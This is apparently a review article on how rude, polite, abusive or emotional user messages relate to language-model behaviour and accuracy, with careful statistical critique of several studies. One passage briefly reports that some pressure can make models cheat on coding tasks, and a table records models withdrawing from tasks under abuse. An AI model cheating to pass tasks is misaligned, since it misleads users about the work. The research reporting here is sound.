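A user's first message may also reflect earlier experience with the same model. Someone frustrated by FastChat-T5 on Monday could open with an insult on Tuesday, and the analysis would count it as selection. Zeng and colleagues couldn't check for this because the data contain no user identifiers. They also couldn't separate conversations in which users chose a model from anonymous "battles", in which users didn't know which model they were talking to. A ranking of the most abused models is still a poor guide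 to which ones provoke abuse, but it remains uncertain exactly how much abuse comes from models attracting hostile users and how much from models provoking users.

### Why does hostility follow apologies?

In the 2023 conversations, users were more likely to be hostile after the assistant apologised than after its other replies.

Zeng and colleagues examined 721,020 assistant replies that were followed by another user message. They used word patterns to flag hostile messages, and found one after 3.16% of the 59,300 replies that contained an apology and after 1.66% of the other replies.

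The paper mostly expresses the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Here it is:

$$\frac{0.0316/0.9684}{0.0166/0.9834}\approx 1.93$$

With apologies as the only predictor, the odds ratio is 1.94 (1 would mean no difference). It falls to 1.56 after adjustment for refusals, hedging, reply length, the reply's place in the conversation and conversation length. Hostile users also tend to stay hostile, so the researchers then adjusted for whether the user's previous message was hostile, and the ratio fell to 1.25. On the same messages, the harassment labels gave larger ratios, 2.19 before that last adjustment and 1.64 after it.

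In a sample of 60 replies flagged by the apology patterns, 53 did apologize, and 30 of those 53 also refused or gave no real answer. A user who reads "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" may be reacting to the refusal rather than the apology. Excluding replies that matched the refusal patterns did not weaken the association, but those patterns would miss an apology followed by a vague non-answer.

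Another problem is that the word patterns used to measure hostility count "stop apologising" as an aggressive demand, and users have little reason to write that unless the assistant has apologised. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the unreliable categories, which were demands, swearing and identity hate. The odds ratio rose slightly, to 1.69, so those categories do not explain the association.

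However, jailbreaks and sexual requests make up almost 90% of the narrower measure's flags across the whole dataset. A jailbreak right after an apology may come from a user who was refused and is trying again, perhaps without anger.

The relationship reversed when the researchers compared whole models. Models that apologised more often tended to receive less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47 across the 24 models, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Both findings can be true, although they seem to conflict, as an example with two invented models shows.

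| Per 1,000 replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 200 | 50 |
| Hostile messages after apologies | 2 (1%) | 2 (4%) |
| Hostile messages after other replies | 4 (0.5%) | 19 (2%) |
| All hostile messages | 6 | 21 |

With either model, users are twice as likely to be hostile after an apology as after other replies. Model A apologises four times as often as Model B but receives less than a third as much hostility, because its users are calmer after every kind of reply. Perhaps Model A makes fewer mistakes or attracts more patient people.

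Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. When Zeng and colleagues analysed 23 models one at a time, apologies were associated with more hostility in 20, although the difference was statistically significant in only 13. Meanwhile, the models that apologised most tended to have had more post-training, and they probably gave better answers too.

Neither pattern shows how an apology affects a user. Suppose a model has failed twice to fix a program and the user writes "still broken". The model apologises, but its next fix fails too and the user swears at it. The failed fixes could have caused both the apology and the swearing. In the comparison between models, better training could likewise cause both more apologies and fewer angry users.

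Zeng and colleagues suspect that apologies themselves annoy users further, because models have learned to appease people with a quick "sorry" when they should be fixing the problem. This is plausible. A developer could test it by randomly showing users the same answer with or without an apology and counting the hostile messages that follow. Zeng and colleagues recommend an experiment of this kind but had only past conversations to work with.

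### How do models respond when the abuse continues?

Guey and colleagues scripted the user's side of their five-turn conversations so they could compare models under the same abuse. The user starts with a neutral request, then moves through frustration, an insult and personal abuse to sustained abuse. The researchers wrote eight scripts, two each for coding, factual questions, planning and writing, and ran each one three times in English and three times in Chinese.

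The tests took place in July 2026. Three other language models labelled each reply, and each reply got the label that at least two of them chose. The table shows how many of each model's 48 final replies received each label.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Stated availability | Task work | Boundary setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
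| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |

Task work means the reply contained some substantive code, editing, planning, explanation or fact. Boundary setting means the reply explicitly responded to how the user was treating the assistant. A reply can have several labels, so the rows don't add up to 48.

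In all 48 of its final replies, Claude Fable 5 said that help was still available, and in 47 it addressed the user's behaviour. But it stepped back from the task in 42 replies and did some work in only seven. A user who had been swearing about broken code would typically have received an objection and an offer to resume, but no new code.

In all 48 final replies, Grok 4.5 also wrote that it was available, and in 36 it addressed the user's behaviour. Unlike Claude Fable 5, it did some work on the task in 44. Someone who only wants the program fixed would probably prefer Grok's response, while someone who thinks an assistant should stop serving people who abuse it might prefer Claude's.

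Models from the same company could behave quite differently, so knowing the company is not enough to predict how its next model will respond. GPT-5.5 did some work in 38 of its final replies and never disengaged for good, while GPT-5.6 Sol did some work in 12 and disengaged for good in 15.

Low figures for task work need some caution. The scripts continued whatever the model said, so a user could be furious at the fifth turn about a question the model had answered perfectly at the first, which may have left little to do. The labelling models were given only the latest message and its reply, and they did not check whether any work was correct, so Grok's 44 working replies could include wrong or repeated answers.

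Before the fifth and final turn, the eight models almost never announced that they would not continue the conversation. They did so in none of the 384 replies at each of the first three turns, in four at the fourth and in 62 at the fifth. Only one of the four conversations with such an announcement at the fourth turn had another at the fifth. The study measured what the models wrote, so a reply labelled "hard disengagement" did not necessarily close the chat, although some deployed systems can now do that.

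The late jump could mean that the effect of abuse builds up until the model ends the conversation. It could also come from the wording of the final message. For example, if a user tells an assistant to shut up, it may end the conversation because it is following that instruction.

A smaller comparison suggests that insults make models more likely to disengage than repeated complaints do. On two of the tasks, the researchers also ran conversations in which the user stayed frustrated but never became insulting. The models disengaged for good in 1 of these 64 conversations (1.6%), compared with 11 of 96 abusive conversations on the same tasks (11.5%). But the scripts also differed in other ways, including how repetitive they were, so the comparison can't show that the insults caused the difference.

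Overall, hard disengagement was about as common in English (30 of 192 conversations) as in Chinese (32 of 192). Individual models behaved differently in the two languages, but not all in the same direction.

The figures for hard disengagement are the most reliable part of the table. Guey and colleagues compared the automatic labels with those of human coders using F1, a score that falls with missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 only when there are none. F1 was 0.84 for hard disengagement and between 0.64 and 0.68 for soft withdrawal. The large gaps between models are probably real, but a difference of two or three replies in the soft withdrawal column means little. A model with no hard disengagement in its 48 replies could still have a true rate of up to about 7%.

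The study cannot rule out tone mirroring because none of its labels covered hostile replies. An assistant could keep working and add a sneer without changing its task-work score. A sneer about the user's manners might even count as boundary setting. The labels did not cover apologies either, so the table doesn't show which models tried to appease the user.

### Does swearing make an error harder to fix?

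Searchable also reports that complaints with swearing ended worse than calm ones. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026) ("A huge number of people insult AI") quotes figures from the company's heads of content and digital PR. By the end of the conversation, the error had been fixed for 31% of complaints with swearing and remained unfixed for 35%. For calm, clear corrections, the figures were 41% and 24%. They don't cover about a third of each group, perhaps because the outcome was unclear.

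According to 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* ("Nearly a third of US users swear at AI bots; new Anthropic rules curb malicious behaviour"), the resolution rate was 24% with insults and 35% without. Searchable's staff instead gave those percentages for errors that stayed unfixed, 35% with insults and 24% without. The discrepancy probably comes from a misreading, and the staff's own figures are the better guide. In both versions, swearing went with worse results.

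Some headlines presented this association as a cause. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) led with the share of users who swear. But three days later, on the same site, the headline of *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* (Caddy, 2026) said research suggested that rudeness "makes it less likely to fix your problems".

Searchable's comparison can't establish that, because people swear more at failures that are harder to fix. Suppose that assistants eventually fix 51% of easy errors and 21% of hard ones, and that the user's tone makes no difference at all. If two-thirds of the calm complaints are about easy errors, the assistants will fix 41% of them:

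$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 51\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 21\% = 41\%$$

If only one-third of the complaints with swearing are about easy errors, the figure for those is:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 51\% + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 21\% = 31\%$$

These match Searchable's repair rates exactly, even though swearing has no effect in this example. The fix rates and the mix of errors are invented, but the basic assumption is realistic. Most people swear only after the assistant has made the same mistake several times, and by then the easy explanations have usually failed.

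Searchable's data on what provokes abuse fit this account. 葉 reports that 52% of abusive messages followed ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers, or misunderstood requests, while only 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. Abuse mostly came after something had already gone wrong, so it is a sign that a conversation is going badly, whether or not it also makes the conversation worse.

The timing of the outburst also matters. If a user swears and then closes the window, the assistant has no chance to fix its mistake, and Searchable could count that error as unfixed. A user who calmly points out the mistake may be planning to stay and try again.

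Calm corrections may also contain more information. Searchable compared swearing with corrections that were both calm and clear, and "you've used last year's tax rates" is far more informative than "this is garbage". According to NEWStalk 870, the company advises users to say exactly what went wrong and skip any preamble, polite or rude, which would be sensible even if swearing had no effect.

Failures that draw a complaint of any kind are unusual. *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. Searchable's comparison covers only the minority of errors that users noticed and mentioned, so its repair rates are a poor guide to how often assistants correct their mistakes in general.

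Hard tasks can also make it look as though models are mirroring their users. In TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), Connor Frank, who wrote a report on the subject for the testing company Vals, says that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". If a difficult bug leads both the user and the model to swear, their language will match even though neither is responding to the other.

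Searchable could estimate the effect of swearing more accurately by comparing complaints about the same kind of error after the same number of failed attempts. Experiments can improve on this by asking the same question rudely and politely, which keeps its difficulty constant.

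## Does a rude or polite prompt change how accurate the answer is?

The first large experiment to ask models the same questions in several tones found that very rude prompts made some models less accurate. A much-publicised experiment from October 2025 found that GPT-4o was most accurate when the researchers insulted it. Later tests have mostly found small differences, and whether rudeness helps or hurts depends on the model and the exact wording.

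### Eight levels of politeness

For *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. They then gave several models more than 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions in each language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in English at five of the eight levels.

| Politeness level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
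|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (most polite) | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 |
| 4 | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 1 (rudest) | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did much worse at the rudest level, but their scores didn't fall steadily as the prompts became less polite. GPT-3.5 lost less than three points between level 8 (the most polite) and level 2, then another five at level 1 (the rudest). In Japanese, it scored highest at level 2 and lowest at level 1.

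GPT-4 was slightly more accurate at the rudest level than at the most polite one. It scored highest at level 4 and lowest at level 3, a difference of 5.2 points. With 5,700 questions, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. But the prompts at these adjacent levels were almost equally polite, so something else about the wording probably caused it.

Llama 2's score of 28.4% is close to the 25% that guessing would give, but part of the drop could come from the model refusing to answer the insulting prompt rather than reasoning worse. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right option appeared anywhere in the reply, so a refusal that named no option counted as wrong. They noted in connection with another task that models may refuse very disrespectful prompts.

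The researchers also asked the models to summarize news articles. In English, automatic scores for the summaries' quality barely changed with politeness, but the summaries got shorter as the prompts became less polite, then longer again at the rudest level for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

### The finding that rudeness helps

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that GPT-4o became more accurate as the prompts became ruder. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and history. They tested each question with a very polite, polite, rude and very rude opening, and with no opening as the neutral version. They told GPT-4o to reply with only the letter of the answer and ran the set ten times in each tone.

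Accuracy rose at every step from very polite openings (80.8%) to very rude ones (84.8%). The very rude openings included "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" and "Hey gofer, figure this out." These are much milder than the rudest English prompt in the 2024 study, which called the model a scumbag.

Four percentage points on 50 questions is a difference of two questions:

$$(0.848-0.808)\times 50 = 2$$

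Every very polite run got 40 or 41 questions right, and every very rude run got between 41 and 43. Deep Research also supplied the answer key, and one or two mistakes in it would be as large as the difference between the two tones.

The result spread quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported it for Fortune in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, including the researchers' warning that rudeness could do harm in the longer term. Chong (2025), in *The Politeness Paradox* on the website of a United Nations University computing centre, wrote that the very low p-values made chance "an unlikely explanation". A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if tone had no effect. Several of the p-values were indeed below 0.001, but they bear on a narrower question than whether rudeness makes GPT-4o more accurate.

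### Ten runs are not ten times as many questions

Dobariya and Kumar ran the same 50 questions ten times in each tone, then compared the ten scores for one tone with the ten for another. This tests whether the difference between tones could come from random variation between runs, but not whether it would appear with other questions.

Weighing one Dutchman and one Belgian ten times each shows very reliably which man is heavier, but it is almost useless for comparing Dutch and Belgian people in general. For that, weighing more people once each would be much better than weighing the same two again.

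A test of whether rudeness helps in general has to treat the questions as the sample. The most favourable case for the October finding is that two questions changed from wrong to right with the ruder opening and none changed the other way. If tone made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. The chance that both would go the same way is:

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.5$$

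That is a p-value of 0.5, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even six changes would be statistically significant only if all went the same way (p ≈ 0.03). This calculation is simplified, because the published scores are averages over ten runs and some questions will have changed in only some runs. But it shows why a net change of two questions is weak evidence.

More generally, if a change of tone alters the result on a share $f$ of the questions, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy on $N$ questions is roughly:

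$$\text{margin}\approx 2\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

If tone changes the result on 5% of questions, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is 6.3 percentage points with 50 questions, 1.9 with 570 and 0.6 with 5,700. A four-point difference is well within the margin for 50 questions.

This mistake is common enough that people have written software to prevent it. *evalci* (2026) describes a library for comparing test results and cites work by Miller in which the correct standard error, a measure of uncertainty, could be more than three times the one researchers usually report. Rewording a question doesn't make it independent either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases.

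In a longer paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran their 50-question test on GPT-4o in February 2026. These are the percentages of correct answers in both runs.

| Tone | First test (2025) | Second test (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 |

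Scores no longer rose steadily, and the gap between very polite and very rude prompts shrank from two questions to a fifth of a question. The neutral score fell by 1.8 points, even though neutral prompts have no polite or rude opening that could have affected it.

The significance tests also gave contradictory results. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in the first test (p = 0.0024) but significantly better in the second (p = 0.023). OpenAI may have changed the model between the tests, but the results don't settle whether saying "please" improves accuracy.

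After the second test, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote about the same researchers' work on computing costs under a headline that still began with the original claim that being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy.

### What did the larger tests find?

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) had already shown that politeness can greatly affect accuracy on single questions but has very little effect on average. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of 198 PhD-level science questions 100 times per wording. One wording began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question".

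On one question, GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one of these openings, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other opening. The researchers had 100 attempts at each question, so they could be confident that these differences weren't luck. But the differences largely cancelled out over the whole set of questions.

Meincke and colleagues then counted the questions that each model got right in most of its attempts. GPT-4o scored 4.0 points higher with the order than with "please", while GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with "please". The GPT-4o mini difference was the only statistically significant one among six comparisons of the two openings.

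Dropping an instruction about the format of the answer had a clearer effect. It cut the share of questions the models answered correctly all 100 times by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The Wharton test used an order, not an insult, so it is better evidence about "please" than about abuse.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared a very polite opening, a very rude one and no opening on 1,446 questions from six subjects. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using wording from the October 2025 study. They also ran each question ten times, but averaged those runs before calculating the uncertainty across questions. Readers can therefore use their confidence intervals to judge whether an effect would appear with other questions of the same kind.

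For each model and subject, the very rude version was compared with the neutral one and with the very polite one, making 36 comparisons. The neutral or very polite version did better in 27, the very rude version in five, and there was no difference in four. Only three differences were statistically significant, none for Gemini. In philosophy, GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points lower and Llama 3.2 points lower with very rude wording than with neutral wording, and in law Llama scored 1.9 points lower.

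Those 27 results are weaker evidence than they look. Each rude score counts twice, once against the neutral score and once against the polite one, so a rude score that is low by chance produces two results against rudeness. The researchers also didn't adjust for making 36 comparisons, of which one or two would probably reach significance by chance. A few of the published averages don't match their own confidence intervals, although correcting them wouldn't change which tone scored higher in any of the 36.

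Cai and colleagues conclude that the effects fade when they combine subjects, but their figures only partly support this. After they pooled the science subjects and the humanities subjects, three of 12 comparisons with the rude version were significant, a higher share than before pooling. The rude version did worse in 11 of the 12 and scored 0.9 points lower on average across all 12, a small difference.

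The follow-up by Dobariya and Kumar also included a larger test, with ten questions from each of 57 subjects. GPT-4o scored 81.2% with very rude prompts and 81.3% with neutral ones, so rudeness had practically no effect on the model that had produced the well-known earlier result. With very rude prompts, GPT-5 nano scored 4.4 points lower than with neutral ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.6 points higher.

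Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers on all ten runs, so repeating the test added no information. The researchers therefore compared the tones question by question, as they should have done for the other models. The model scored 3.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.015). Rudeness, or at least this wording of it, seemed to lower this small model's accuracy.

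In the October 2025 paper, the researchers suggested that more advanced models might ignore tone. An easy test can give that impression. In the follow-up, GPT-5 nano scored more than 99% in every tone on the original 50 questions, so its scores could hardly differ between tones. On the harder set, it was one of the two models most sensitive to tone.

Mehta and colleagues also compared 22,500 replies to prompts of varying politeness, but they did not measure accuracy. None of the eight scores in their quality measure depends on whether the facts are correct, so a fluent false answer can score as well as a true one.

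According to their abstract, polite prompts improved quality by up to 11%. That figure seems to come from Llama's scores after a polite or rude conversation, not from the tone of the prompt itself. In English, plain commands such as "Explain quantum entanglement" averaged 0.628 across the five models, and friendly, polite requests averaged 0.595. The differences between prompt types weren't statistically significant in English or Hindi.

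The differences between tones were significant in Spanish, where ruder wording scored higher. Prompts that challenged the model, with lines like "Seriously? You don't already know ...", scored 0.068 higher than friendly, polite ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to a Spanish preference for direct, expressive speech. It might also be because the automatic measure rewards concise, readable text and blunt prompts produce more of it.

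### What else changes when the tone changes?

It is hard to make a prompt ruder without changing anything else. "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" adds words to the prompt and also states that there is a question to solve. "Try to focus" is rude in context, but it is also an instruction that a model might follow. If accuracy changes, the cause could be the tone, the extra words or the instruction.

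Kumar and Dobariya addressed one of these problems in their July 2026 study of computing costs by writing seven openings of similar length, but the openings still gave different instructions. One rude opening forbade extra text, the polite one told the model to evaluate the question "carefully", and the neutral one asked for "the single letter" of the correct option. Meanwhile, the system prompt told the model to reason step by step.

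The July study used the same 570 questions and four models as the test published in May, but the researchers worded the openings differently and asked for visible reasoning. In the May paper, the researchers describe an instruction to reply with only a letter, which they apparently used for the larger set too. Comparing the two studies shows how much these details can matter. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

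| Model and study | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o, July | 88.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5 nano, May | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 nano, July | 86.3 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, May | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, July | 88.5 | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, May | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, July | 86.5 | 88.3 | 86.0 |

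For three of the four models, the difference in accuracy between very rude and neutral prompts changed direction. GPT-5 nano scored 4.4 points lower with very rude prompts the first time and 0.6 points higher the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0.6 points higher to 2.4 points lower. For GPT-4o, both differences were tiny. Only Flash Lite did worse with very rude prompts both times.

In the May paper, Dobariya and Kumar suggested that tone switches models between different modes of reasoning, though they call these modes speculative. They suggested that GPT-5 nano treats hostility as a possible attack and puts effort into safety checks instead of the question. The July results make this explanation less likely, because hostile openings no longer hurt GPT-5 nano's accuracy. However, the new wording may also have looked less like an attack.

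In July, Flash Lite's replies again didn't vary between runs, and it answered 17 more questions correctly with the neutral opening than with the plain "rude" one. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that it got wrong only with the rude opening, so it must have got about eight wrong only with the neutral one. If tone made no difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 200 tests, so the effect is probably real for these two openings.

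In about 20 of the 25 cases, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. One physics question was about launching something from a moving truck. After the rude opening, the model applied a standard formula and dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant, in a reply of 435 tokens. It got the right answer after the neutral opening, when it worked through the motion in full and used 10,358 tokens.

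Telling Flash Lite not to waste time could well have made it rush the truck question. Across all 570 questions, however, its replies to the rude opening were on average 35% longer than its replies to the neutral one, even though the rude opening forbade extra text. The model seems to have rushed some questions and written at length on others.

To separate the effect of an insult from the effect of a request for brevity, a developer would need to test four versions of each prompt: polite and rude, each with and without a request for a short answer. *Does Being Rude to AI Work?* (Bennett, 2026) separated the two effects in a test of six models for Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, and much of the apparent saving in tokens from rude prompts disappeared.

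Studies without such a separation disagree even on whether rudeness makes replies shorter. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) simulated users with different manners asking for help with recipes. Impolite users typically got shorter replies than polite, engaged ones, but users focused purely on efficiency got the shortest. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found, by contrast, that prompts without polite wording got replies about 14 tokens longer on average.

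### Reasoning models and coding agents

Most of these accuracy results come from models that were small or old by late 2026. Newer reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, which might help them ignore an insult, but the little evidence available doesn't show that they always do.

*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) tested models that judge how well search results match a query. With one reasoning model, rude prompts led to 120% more reasoning tokens than neutral prompts but the lowest agreement with the reference judgements. But the researchers acknowledge that their rude wording also changed the instructions about how much to explain.

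The study may also explain some of the conflicting results. One model, from DeepSeek, was too lenient when the prompt was neutral. Very polite and very rude prompts both made it stricter, and so closer to the strict reference judgements. If the reference had been more lenient, the same shift would have made the model less accurate. Tone can therefore appear to improve a model's judgement when it has only moved the threshold for saying yes. This explanation best fits tasks such as grading and filtering, and it's less clear how it would account for a wrong answer in physics.

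For coding agents, the closest evidence involves difficult users who aren't necessarily rude. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested agents on software tasks with a simulated user who was either neutral or an "expert nitpicker". Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of tasks with the neutral user and 22.7% with the nitpicker, while GPT-5.5 solved 29.3% and 25.3%. With the nitpicker, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score was 2.7 points lower and Kimi K2.6's was 1.3 points higher.

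These percentages are consistent with a set of 75 tasks, in which case Opus's drop would be five tasks and Kimi's gain one. The nitpicker also changed much more than the tone. Conversations with three of the four agents became nearly twice as long, so the agents had more messages to handle and more chances to break something that worked.

A cleaner experiment would keep the task and the success criteria the same and change only how the user expresses themselves. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) was designed to do this for agents that use tools, though it varies users' emotions and not just their politeness.

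### What can a user expect?

On average, insulting a model seems to lower its accuracy slightly. Across the eight pairs of scores in the table above, models scored about 1.4 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, and the pooled results from Cai and colleagues suggest a drop of about 0.9 points. Someone who asks 20 factual questions a week would get one extra wrong answer every five weeks if accuracy fell by one point.

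That average is a poor guide to any particular model. In those eight comparisons, accuracy with very rude prompts ranged from 4.4 points lower than with neutral prompts to 0.6 points higher, and the effect reversed for most of the models when the researchers reworded the prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that the link between tone and quality is not stable across generations of models. The largest losses came from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are long out of date, and from a prompt much ruder than those in most later tests.

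The Wharton test showed that using "please" or "I order you" can make a large difference to accuracy on a single question, but nobody has found a way to predict which will help. Someone who needs to be sure of an answer would do better to ask again in different words and see whether the answer changes. A company that sends the same prompt thousands of times can also test several wordings on a few hundred of its own questions, preferably with more than one version of each tone.

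Most people already write prompts close to the neutral ones in these experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the tone of users in 250,000 conversations and found that 81.5% were blunt, meaning they gave terse, unsoftened commands. Only 0.9% were rude and 5.6% polite, so few users could gain accuracy by removing polite wording.

The information in a request probably matters more than how polite or rude it is. *RealSWE* (2026) varied both the information and the style of requests to coding agents, and found that including the behaviour the user wanted and why they wanted it was particularly valuable.

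## Do fear, urgency, anger and encouragement change what models do?

Pleading with a model, threatening it or telling it you are furious rarely changes the accuracy of its factual answers by more than a percentage point or two. Some kinds of pressure have larger effects in coding tasks where a model can cheat, but the messages in those experiments often also hint that cheating is acceptable.

### "This is very important to my career"

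Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) popularized emotional framing in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. Their technique, EmotionPrompt, adds one of 11 sentences or short passages to the end of an ordinary prompt. Examples include "This is very important to my career", "You'd better be sure" and "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence". They tested it on 45 tasks with six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported improvements of 8% on a set of simple tasks called Instruction Induction and 115% on harder tasks from BIG-Bench.

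These scores are averages across the six models. On BIG-Bench, guessing scores 0 and a human expert scores 100.

| Test | Ordinary prompt | Average of the 11 additions | Best of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

A typical addition raised scores by less than half a point, but lowered GPT-4's score on the simple tasks by 1.8 points. The reported improvements match the last column, for which the researchers picked the best addition after seeing the scores. Picking the best one this way would produce a gain even if emotion had no effect. If the additions moved scores at random with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 11 would score about 3.2 points above their average.

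The 115% figure also depends on a very low starting score. It is the average of two gains on BIG-Bench. The best addition raised the score by 17% with human-written prompts and by 213%, from 2.39 to 7.47, with program-written prompts.

Some of the additions were hardly emotional, such as one that asked only for a confidence score. The most effective one on BIG-Bench mentioned the user's career, but it also asked the model to explain its main reasons, and that request alone could change an answer.

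On a test of truthfulness, where a model can avoid saying anything false by saying almost nothing, the additions raised the model Vicuna's share of truthful answers from 77% to 82% on average. But its share of informative answers fell from 32% to 5%.

Li and colleagues also asked 106 people, mostly students, to rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, and the answers to emotional prompts scored 10.9% higher on average. In one of the two cases where the answer to the emotional prompt did worse, it used firmer words such as "completely" where the ordinary answer had said "generally". The researchers suggest that the phrase "You'd better be sure" in the prompt may have encouraged this more certain wording.

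### Do emotional openings affect accuracy?

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence before each question to convey the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. One of the angry openings was "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!"

The table shows, in percentage points, how each opening changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without an opening, all four models scored between 93.9% and 95.0%.

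| Opening | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.20 | −1.80 | −0.38 | −0.15 |
| Disgust | +0.18 | −0.35 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Fear | +0.10 | −1.34 | −0.31 | +0.08 |
| Happiness | +0.15 | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.22 |
| Sadness | +0.45 | −0.90 | −0.18 | +0.21 |
| Surprise | −0.35 | −1.60 | +0.06 | −0.19 |

Anger lowered all four scores. Happiness raised them all, but by only one or two correct answers per thousand. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the question also made little difference. Paraphrasing the question itself lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar form of the new text, though the paraphrasing may also have introduced mistakes into some problems.

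They tested DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen on five more sets of questions. Accuracy on medical exam questions was about as stable as on mathematics. The openings caused somewhat larger shifts in reading comprehension and common-sense science, with accuracy tending to fall slightly on the science questions. The openings also caused a few clear drops in difficult general reasoning. The largest differences were on questions about social situations, but an emotion that helped one model could hurt another. A question about why someone left a party early already involves feelings, so a model may have trouble separating the user's mood from the story.

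Stating the emotion more strongly made little further difference. On the medical questions, the researchers compared "I am angry" with "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry", and did the same for the other five emotions. Accuracy fell only slightly, if at all.

GPT-4o had written the openings for the main experiment, so the researchers also asked four graduate students to write some without AI help. The students' openings were often milder. For one question about medical ethics, a student wrote "I'm frustrated by this ethical dilemma in medical practice", while GPT-4o wrote "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" Qwen3 was about equally accurate with both kinds of opening, but the comparison included only 219 questions that could be scored and could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

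### Choosing an emotion for each question

Small average effects can hide larger effects on individual questions, as Meincke and colleagues found with "please". Zhao and colleagues tried to exploit this with EmotionRL, a method that chooses an emotional opening for each question.

They first ran every training question through a model six times, once with each emotion, and recorded a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. They then turned the six results into weights:

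$$w_k=\frac{e^{\,r_k-\bar r}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}e^{\,r_j-\bar r}}$$

Here $r_k$ is the result with emotion $k$, and $\bar r$ is the average of the six results. If only the happy opening leads to a correct answer, happiness gets a weight of 0.35 and the other emotions get 0.13 each. If all six succeed or all six fail, every emotion gets the same weight, so the question doesn't help in choosing between them.

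Next, they trained a small network to predict the weights from a numerical representation of each question's meaning. For a new question, the network picks the emotion with the highest predicted weight, and the language model answers once with the opening for that emotion.

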